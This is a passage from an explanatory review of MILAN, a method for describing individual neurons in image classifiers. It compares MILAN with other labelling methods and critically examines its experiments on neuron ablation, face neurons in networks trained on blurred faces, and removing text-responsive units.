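and then gave each one less weight the more likely it had been to enter the sample. This technique, called importance sampling, corrects for the uneven choice of photographs. With 90 photographs and two raters for each, the cost fell to $0.72 per description.

Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of photographs and both raters say that it is in a particular one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

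(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31.

The researchers used this probability instead of simply counting votes. The table's columns for people assume 1% for every concept. Another version used SigLIP's estimate instead, which made the results more accurate in trial runs but less independent of SigLIP.

The crowd study didn't test MILAN because it included only the five methods that had done best with a single concept. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that people and SigLIP rank the methods in a similar order. This is mostly right, but on the ResNet50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth of the five with SigLIP to second with people, when SigLIP has no influence on the ratings. It is the only method whose score doesn't fall. SigLIP may therefore undervalue longer, freely written descriptions, in which case it could undervalue MILAN's too. The transformer shows no such pattern,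 and the human scores come from only 100 neurons per network, so this is only weak evidence that MILAN would have done much better with human judges.

The results may also be biased in favour of the winner, Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng developed. Its best version uses SigLIP to choose the descriptions that SigLIP then scores. It also came first with human raters, which makes the shared model less of a concern.

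### Methods that experiment on the neuron

MILAN generates its description from a fixed set of images and never checks it. MAIA can use the neuron's top images, generate new ones or edit existing ones, and measure how the neuron responds. In the underwater case, it could generate a picture of a blue car and test whether the neuron responds to it.

With SigLIP as judge, MAIA has a correlation of .140 on the ResNet50, compared with .092 for MILAN. On the transformer it has .150, compared with .019, but most of that gap could come from the missing activation maps. The improvement seems small for a method that can run experiments, and CLIP-Dissect, which runs none, does better on both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on large language models focus on the strongest responses and write descriptions that are too specific for the weaker ones. They also found the quality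 of these descriptions less consistent. MAIA is also expensive. Describing 100 ResNet50 neurons with GPT-4o cost about $65, including repeat runs for about ten neurons that got no description the first time.

LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, runs experiments in a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new concept based on the names and their scores. Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best concepts, and LINE outputs the concept with the highest score. One neuron's list began with names like "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". For a quarter of the neurons,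 on average, the highest-scoring concept was not on the starting list.

In the test with generated pictures, LINE had an average AUC of .95 across six networks, compared with .84 for CLIP-Dissect, .82 for INVERT and .76 for Describe-and-Dissect. The comparison doesn't include MILAN. LINE has an advantage in this test because it looks for concepts whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and the test then uses pictures from the same generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked this by giving LINE a different generator. Its AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Its correlations, which aren't measured on generated pictures, hardly changed.

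They also tried using an image-editing model to remove the described object from photographs. When they took out a volcano or a steam train, the neurons that LINE had labelled with those words became almost inactive. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, since little else in the photograph should have changed. But the editing sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so a failed test doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

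Describe-and-Dissect's last place is surprising, since crowd workers had preferred it to the alternatives by a wide margin. A bug in its code affected its results on the two transformers, but Describe-and-Dissect also scored below CLIP-Dissect on all four convolutional networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to its use of cropped images, which they think makes its descriptions too broad, such as "various perched creatures". Workers who see ten pictures of perched creatures could well approve of that phrase, even if most pictures of perched creatures don't activate the neuron. MILAN's descriptions are usually general too, but they did badly with both the crowd workers and the generated pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues call MILAN's labels overly specific, which doesn't fit the vague examples in the other papers.

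Even the correlation varies between studies. For the same type of layer in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, both with SigLIP as the judge, Oikarinen and colleagues report .190 for CLIP-Dissect and .153 for Describe-and-Dissect, while Zaigrajew and colleagues report about .033 and .066, which reverses the order. The two groups ran Describe-and-Dissect with different language models and may have converted SigLIP's output into probabilities differently. MILAN's .092 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same study, where it is about half of CLIP-Dissect's.

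## What the descriptions have been used for

A description can help someone who works with a network even if it is vague or partly wrong. Hernandez and colleagues argue that the final test of an interpretability tool is whether it gives people insights they can act on. They used MILAN to study which neurons an image classifier depends on, to check whether classifiers trained on blurred faces still respond to faces, and to make a classifier a little harder to mislead with text.

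### Which neurons a classifier depends on

In the first experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on the captions for the convolutional seed networks and used it to describe neurons in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The descriptions covered the neurons in the first convolutional layer and the four residual stages, which have 1,024 units in total.

They then gave each neuron seven scores based only on the wording of its description. Four scores count the nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. Two more are the number of words and the depth of the parse tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. The last score, the maximum word difference, is the largest distance between any two words when each word is represented as a vector. The table shows the first six scores, counted by hand, for two neuron descriptions from the MILAN paper.

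| Score | "dog faces and cupcakes" | "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 3 | 2 |
| Verbs | 0 | 0 |
| Adjectives | 0 | 2 |
| Prepositions | 0 | 1 |
| Words | 4 | 6 |
| Levels in the parse tree | 2 | 4 |

"Dog faces and cupcakes" should also have a large maximum word difference, since dogs and cupcakes have little to do with each other.

For each score, Hernandez and colleagues ranked the neurons from highest to lowest, set the top 2% to zero, and measured the network's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. They then repeated this with the next 2%, and so on, keeping the earlier neurons at zero. For comparison, they also set neurons to zero in five random orders.

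Accuracy fell quickly when Hernandez and colleagues removed neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they removed random neurons or neurons whose descriptions had many nouns. Removing neurons with a large maximum difference between the words in their descriptions reduced accuracy substantially less than removing random ones. They conclude that neurons for attributes and relations are relatively important to the network, and that neurons for dissimilar concepts are less important.

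The scores are crude measures of what a neuron does. Prepositions such as "of" count even when they don't express a spatial relation. The maximum word difference covers any two words in the description, so a long description of a single thing can also score high. One of the first ten neurons removed for their adjectives had a garbled description, so bad wording can push a neuron to the top of the ranking.

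Ties in the number of adjectives are another problem. In the tests on held-out neurons, MILAN's descriptions averaged about half an adjective each. If the ResNet18 descriptions are similar, at least half of that network's neurons have no adjective. Once the neurons with adjectives run out, the order depends on how the program breaks ties, which the paper doesn't specify. The early part of each accuracy curve is therefore the most informative.

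### Does the layer explain the result?

Hernandez and colleagues also report that neurons whose descriptions have many adjectives are most common in early layers, those with prepositions make up the largest share of the middle layers, and those with large word differences are most common in late layers. Their location matters because the stages of a ResNet18 differ greatly in size.

| Part of the ResNet18 | Units | Expected number in a random 2% | Share of the part lost if 20 units go |
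|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 64 | 1.3 | 31% |
| First residual stage | 64 | 1.3 | 31% |
| Second residual stage | 128 | 2.6 | 16% |
| Third residual stage | 256 | 5.1 | 8% |
| Fourth residual stage | 512 | 10.2 | 4% |

Half of the neurons in a random selection come from the last stage, where each one is only a small part of the total. Removing 20 units from the first convolutional layer instead would cut nearly a third of the information that all later stages depend on. Removing neurons by a ranking that favours early or middle layers would therefore probably do more damage than random removal, even if adjectives and prepositions had nothing to do with importance. A ranking that favours the last stage would probably do less, so layer position could account for both of the main findings.

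A better comparison would draw the random neurons from the same layers as the ranked ones. If 12 of the first 20 neurons in the adjective ranking came from the first convolutional layer, each random selection of 20 should also include 12 from that layer. Researchers could also rank the neurons within a single stage. Hernandez and colleagues did neither, so the experiment shows that a description's wording is related to the neuron's importance, but not that the wording reveals more about importance than the neuron's layer would.

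The link between adjectives and early layers seems fairly general. *DeViL* measured it in descriptions from a different model, trained on ordinary captioned photographs. For a vision transformer from CLIP, adjectives made up 8.0% of the words in descriptions of the third layer and 6.4% in descriptions of the ninth. For a ResNet50 from CLIP, the share fell only slightly between an early and a late layer, from 6.9% to 6.3%.

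In *AND*, Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) repeated the removal experiment on a network that classifies sounds. The network, an Audio Spectrogram Transformer, reaches 95% accuracy on ESC-50, a collection of recordings in 50 classes, such as "water drops" and "cow". MILAN works only with images, so they used an audio captioning model to describe each recording and the language model Llama 2 to summarise what the descriptions of a neuron's top recordings had in common.

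As in the ResNet18, deeper layers had fewer adjectives per neuron, but removing the neurons with the most adjectives did not reliably do more damage than removing random ones. This is what one would expect if layer size explains the ResNet18 result, because the blocks of a standard transformer all have the same width, so there is no narrow early stage to damage. However, the task, the type of network and the labelling method all changed at once, so this isn't a clean test of that idea.

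Wu and colleagues also found that the kind of adjective in a neuron's summary matters. They separated four common adjectives that describe basic properties of sound ("high-pitched", "high-quality", "clear" and "loud") from more abstract ones such as "dramatic" and "repetitive". Removing neurons whose summaries had many basic adjectives consistently hurt performance more than removing those with many abstract ones, and the difference was over 10% when they removed 10% of all neurons. However, removing the neurons with many basic adjectives did only slightly more damage than removing neurons at random. Simply counting adjectives misses this distinction, and the same could be true for images, where "red" and "similar" would count equally.

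### A neuron for animals and vehicles

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that neurons with a large maximum word difference make the network easier to fool. In the ResNet18, they tested one such neuron, whose description mentions both animals and vehicles. It connects directly to the output layer, and its weights give it a strong influence on the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep".

Hernandez and colleagues took three validation photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted into each an object from another photograph that did contain an animal or vehicle. The network then predicted a different class. When they pasted in a military vehicle, for example, the prediction became "amphibian", which they treat as an animal class unrelated to the pasted object. Mu and Andreas had made similar attacks using neurons whose formulas combined unrelated concepts, and both groups conclude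 that such neurons contribute to the network's mistakes.

This example is weak evidence that a neuron mixes up animals and vehicles. In the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, "amphibian" is the label for amphibious vehicles, and the animals have their own classes, such as "tree frog" and "axolotl". A network could confuse one military vehicle with another without such a neuron. A pasted vehicle that made the network predict "hermit crab" would be better evidence.

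Even then, this neuron might not be responsible, because pasting a large object into a photograph changes the activations of many neurons. One could check by setting only this neuron's activation to zero and running the altered photograph through the network again. If the wrong prediction disappeared, the neuron probably caused it.

### Looking for faces in networks trained on blurred faces

The second experiment was an audit, a check of what a trained network has learned. Other researchers had released a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to keep information about specific people out of trained models. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether networks trained on it still develop neurons that respond to faces.

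The same researchers had also released networks trained on the blurred images, and Hernandez and colleagues used 12 of them. They compared each one with a network of the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. The audit had four steps:

1. Use MILAN to describe a subset of the convolutional units in each network, and the same units in its counterpart.
2. Find all descriptions that contain "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".
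3. Look at the exemplars of these neurons, using only unblurred images.
4. Count the neurons that respond to human faces.

They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary networks (about 18 per network) and a third fewer, 142, in the networks trained on blurred images (about 12 per network).

Inspecting the images in step 3 lets a person remove neurons that the keyword search wrongly counted. The search also picks up descriptions like "dog noses", and MILAN once wrote "faces of things" for a neuron that a person had described as "heads and balloons".

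Inspection can't recover face neurons that the search missed, because nobody looks at them. If a neuron fires on faces but MILAN describes it as "people" or "athletes", the search misses it because the description contains none of the five keywords. MILAN's descriptions are often vague and sometimes describe the surroundings, so the search may have missed quite a few face neurons.

If MILAN missed the same share of face neurons in both groups, both counts would be too low but their ratio would still be right. If the shares differed, the ratio could be badly wrong. Suppose each group had 300 face neurons, and MILAN used one of the keywords for 71% of them in the ordinary networks but only about 47% in those trained on blurred faces. The counts would then be 213 and 142, as published, even though blurring had made no difference. This could happen if neurons in the second group responded less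 cleanly to faces and received vaguer descriptions.

The finding that networks trained on blurred faces still have face neurons is therefore safer than the finding that they have a third fewer. As long as the inspectors judged the images correctly, at least 142 of the units that MILAN described are face neurons. To estimate how many face neurons it missed, one could inspect a random sample of the other neurons. If 3 out of 300 responded to faces and there were 10,000 other neurons, the count would be missing about 100.

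The two groups may differ in more than blurring. The ordinary networks came from torchvision, a public library of trained models, and the others came from the creators of the blurred dataset. If the two sources used different training settings, these could also have affected the number of face neurons.

A network trained on images with blurred human faces could still develop a neuron that fires on sharp ones, for any of three reasons. The training images include sharp faces of dogs and monkeys, which also have eyes, a nose and a mouth. A blurred human face keeps its outline, its colour and its position above a pair of shoulders. And although Hernandez says in MIT News that these networks "have never seen a human face before", the blurring may have missed some faces.

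Finding a face neuron also doesn't show that blurring failed to protect anyone's privacy, because a neuron that responds to faces in general contains no information about a particular person. Hernandez and colleagues asked a related question: whether blurring makes networks rely less on images of people. The number of face neurons is only indirect evidence on that, because the audit didn't measure how the neurons affect the networks' predictions.

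Hernandez and colleagues noticed that several face neurons seemed to respond more to certain groups of people. Their paper shows the exemplars of one neuron that responds mostly to women's faces and one that responds mostly to Asian faces, though neither neuron responds exclusively to one group. In MIT News, Hernandez calls the idea that some neurons respond more to certain groups a hypothesis.

Some of these preferences could be due to chance. Suppose that half of the faces in the probing images are women's, and that a neuron responds equally to women and men. The probability that at least 12 of its 15 exemplars show women is still 1.8%. Among 142 such neurons, two or three would be expected to look selective for women when they aren't. If the probing images contained more women than men, the expected number would be higher. A proper test would measure each neuron's response to many faces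 from different groups, in photographs that are otherwise as similar as possible. MILAN narrowed the search to a few hundred neurons, but it can't replace this test.

### Removing neurons that respond to text

In the third experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to change a network so that it would rely less on a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. They took the idea from earlier work on networks trained on images and text together, which can classify an apple as an iPod if someone has written "iPod" on it.

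The researchers built a small dataset with ten ImageNet classes and 1,000 training images per class. Half of the training images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner, so a network could learn to read the label instead of recognising the object. They trained a new ResNet18 on 90% of these images and used the other 10% for validation. The test set had 100 different images per class, each with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, which was usually wrong.

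The network classified 69.9% of test images correctly when there was no misleading text, but only 58.8% when there was. Hernandez and colleagues then edited it as follows:

1. Use MILAN to describe all 1,024 units in the first convolutional layer and the residual stages.
2. Select the units whose descriptions contain "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300.
3. Remove each of these units by itself, measure how much accuracy on the validation images falls, and put the unit back.
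4. Remove the units for good, one after another, starting with those whose removal did the least harm in step 3.

Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, and removing more did not improve on this. Hernandez and colleagues needed the misleading test images to find this stopping point, but someone repairing a network may not have such images. They therefore also tried stopping at the last point before validation accuracy falls for good, which requires only the validation images. With this rule, they removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points.

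| Network and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, no misleading text | 69.9% |
| Original network, misleading text | 58.8% |
| 8 text units removed, misleading text | 61.9% |
| 13 text units removed, misleading text | 63.7% |
| Control: units removed from all 1,024, misleading text | less than 59.8% |

The misleading text lowers the network's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. Removing 13 units recovers 44% of that loss, and removing 8 recovers 28%. The 28% is the fairer estimate, because the 44% comes from choosing the best stopping point on the test images, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. With 1,000 test images, the gains correspond to 49 and 31 more correct answers. They are probably too large to be chance, but they come from one network trained on one artificial dataset.

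The control in the last row tests whether the descriptions were necessary, since removing a network's least useful neurons might improve its accuracy whatever they respond to. Hernandez and colleagues repeated steps 3 and 4 with all 1,024 units instead of the 300 text units, and accuracy on the misleading images rose by less than 1 point. Sorting by importance can't produce most of the gain on its own, so MILAN's selection of text units must have contributed to it.

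It is less certain that selecting these 300 units contributed to the gain in accuracy because they respond to text. They may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as which layers they come from. A stricter control would select 300 units at random, with the same number from each layer, and sort those. If several such selections improved accuracy by much less than 4.9 points, there would be much stronger evidence that the units' response to text explains the gain.

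The order of removal may also explain why the repair was incomplete. The validation images come from the training data, so half of them carry the correct class name. A neuron that helps the network read the class name therefore improves validation accuracy. The procedure ranks such a neuron as important and removes it last, even though it may cause errors on the misleading images. Measuring importance on images without text would make more sense, because reading can't improve accuracy there.

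The test in step 3 also removes only one neuron at a time. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one does little harm, so both appear unimportant even though the network needs one of them.

### How many neurons really respond to text?

Hernandez and colleagues take the 300 text units, 29% of the units examined, as a sign that the network uses much of its capacity to read labels. They don't report the figure for a ResNet18 trained on the same images without text, so it's unclear whether 29% is unusual.

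*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) suggests that MILAN applies the label "text" very broadly. The paper ran MILAN on 512 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet50 from CLIP, using a million web images as the probing set. MILAN labelled 168 of the neurons (33%) "text". The paper's own method, which uses a language model, gave that label to about 50. For many of the others, it found the specific word that activates the neuron, or a subject that the text is about, such as video games.

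CLIP learned from images paired with text from the web, and many web images contain writing, so a lot of these neurons probably do respond to text. The main problem is that the description "text" doesn't distinguish between them. This might not matter much in the editing experiment, since any neuron that responds to labels is a candidate for removal. But it would matter to someone who wanted to remove only the neurons that respond to one class name. At least one unit in the edited ResNet18 was that specific, responding to the words "airline" and "truck", but its description is just "words and letters".

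Choosing keywords also requires knowing what to look for. Hernandez and colleagues knew to search for text because they had added it themselves. In MIT News, Hernandez describes the more ambitious aim of helping people discover things they didn't expect their model to have learned. If nearly a third of a network's descriptions mention text, someone reading through them would probably notice. A spurious feature that affects only a few neurons would be much easier to overlook, and none of the three experiments tests whether people would find one.

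The choice of labelling method can also affect which neurons a search finds. MILAN labels one ResNet50 neuron in Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) "human hands", while CLIP-Dissect labels it "lobster". *Linear Explanations* describes it as a mixture of crustaceans and wind instruments. People often hold both in their hands, so all three labels may reflect something in the same photographs. But a search for neurons related to people would find this one only with MILAN's description.

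Removing neurons also works only if the unwanted feature is concentrated in a few of them. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) tested this without using descriptions. It scored each neuron by how much the neuron depends on the object rather than the background, then trained a linear classifier on only the neurons with the best scores. It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the kind of image the classifier handles worst, such as an animal in front of an unusual background.

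Using only the best 50 neurons of a ResNet-50 improved this accuracy significantly, and using up to 260 improved it somewhat. The same approach made the results worse with DINOv2, a more recent vision transformer, probably because its neurons mix object and background information, leaving no purely spurious neurons to remove. MILAN's editing experiment used a ResNet18 and might not have worked as well on a transformer.

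### Later uses by other researchers

In 2022, Jacob Andreas told MIT News that researchers were "still a long way off" from explanations that generally help people decide when and how to deploy AI systems, but he expected MILAN to become a useful part of the toolbox. Other researchers have cited it often, but independent applications of the model itself are hard to find. Most later papers either compare other methods with MILAN or cite it as an example of earlier work.

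The dataset has had more practical use than the model. DeViL and MAMI, the two newer captioners described earlier, both learned from MILANNOTATIONS. *DeViL* also trained ClipCap, an existing captioning model, on the same data. ClipCap's average BERTScore was .381, almost the same as DeViL's .382 and above the .362 published for MILAN. On CIDEr, a measure that gives more credit for matching unusual phrases, DeViL scored 33.7 and ClipCap 25.1. These results show that other captioning models can learn from the dataset. However, both papers used it to test captioners, and neither used the resulting descriptions to learn anything new about a network.

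Bai and colleagues judged the human captions unreliable as reference data for comparing methods, so the dataset is more useful for training than for evaluation.

Researchers used MILAN as a baseline in the faithfulness tests of the last section and in the two 2024 papers that labelled ResNet50 neurons. They ran it on new networks, which shows that other groups can use it. But they did so to show how their own methods differ, and they didn't act on its descriptions.

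Wu and colleagues came closest to continuing the original experiments, though they reused only the design, not the model. They repeated the adjective test and also tried to make sound classifiers forget one class at a time. For a class such as "water drops", they removed every neuron whose summary mentioned it. They then measured how much the network's raw output score fell for recordings of that class and for recordings of other classes, and averaged the results over all 50 classes.

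| Neurons removed from the Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Average number | Change for the target class | Change for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| Chosen by labels from a fixed list (text comparison) | 3,317 | −7.18 | −7.41 |
| Chosen by labels from a fixed list (audio comparison) | 3,317 | −4.19 | −4.03 |
| Chosen by words in a free-text summary | 2,808 | −10.73 | −6.83 |

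Only the free-text summaries identified neurons that mattered clearly more for the target class than for others. This supports the idea behind MILAN's editing experiment, that open-ended descriptions can identify useful neurons to remove. The edit was far from precise, because scores for other classes fell almost two thirds as much as scores for the target class. Wu and colleagues also tested a second network, which had first learned from unlabelled audio. When they trained all of it on ESC-50, the free-text method was more selective, and scores fell by 2.00 for the target class and 0.51 for the others. When they trained only its last layer, the difference nearly vanished (0.65 compared with 0.55).

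Some papers discuss MILAN without running it. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) presents it as a step between Network Dissection, which matches neurons to concepts, and methods like Describe-and-Dissect, which use general language models. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) objects that text generators trained on MILAN's annotations perform unevenly when the features come from one network and the neurons from another, such as a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. MILAN does use a ResNet-101 to describe neurons in any network, but in its own tests it scored about the same on the transformer DINO as on the two AlexNets. The 2024 paper also points out that nobody can annotate all the neurons in a model by hand, which is the problem MILAN's captioner was meant to solve.

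Researchers may have practical reasons not to choose MILAN for new projects. *CoSy* counts both the need to train a model and the reliance on MILANNOTATIONS as drawbacks. CLIP-Dissect needs no such training, runs faster and did better in the faithfulness tests.

Methods that describe a neuron in a single step could still be preferable because they need less computation. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds classifiers that make decisions through a small set of named concepts, counts MILAN among these methods and contrasts it with MAIA, the agent that runs experiments before settling on a description. According to the paper, MAIA is impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder but practical for a handful of concepts. *AnyBottle* therefore selects the concepts first and names them afterwards. In the audit of blurred networks, MILAN described a large number of neurons first,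 and people used the descriptions to decide which ones to examine.
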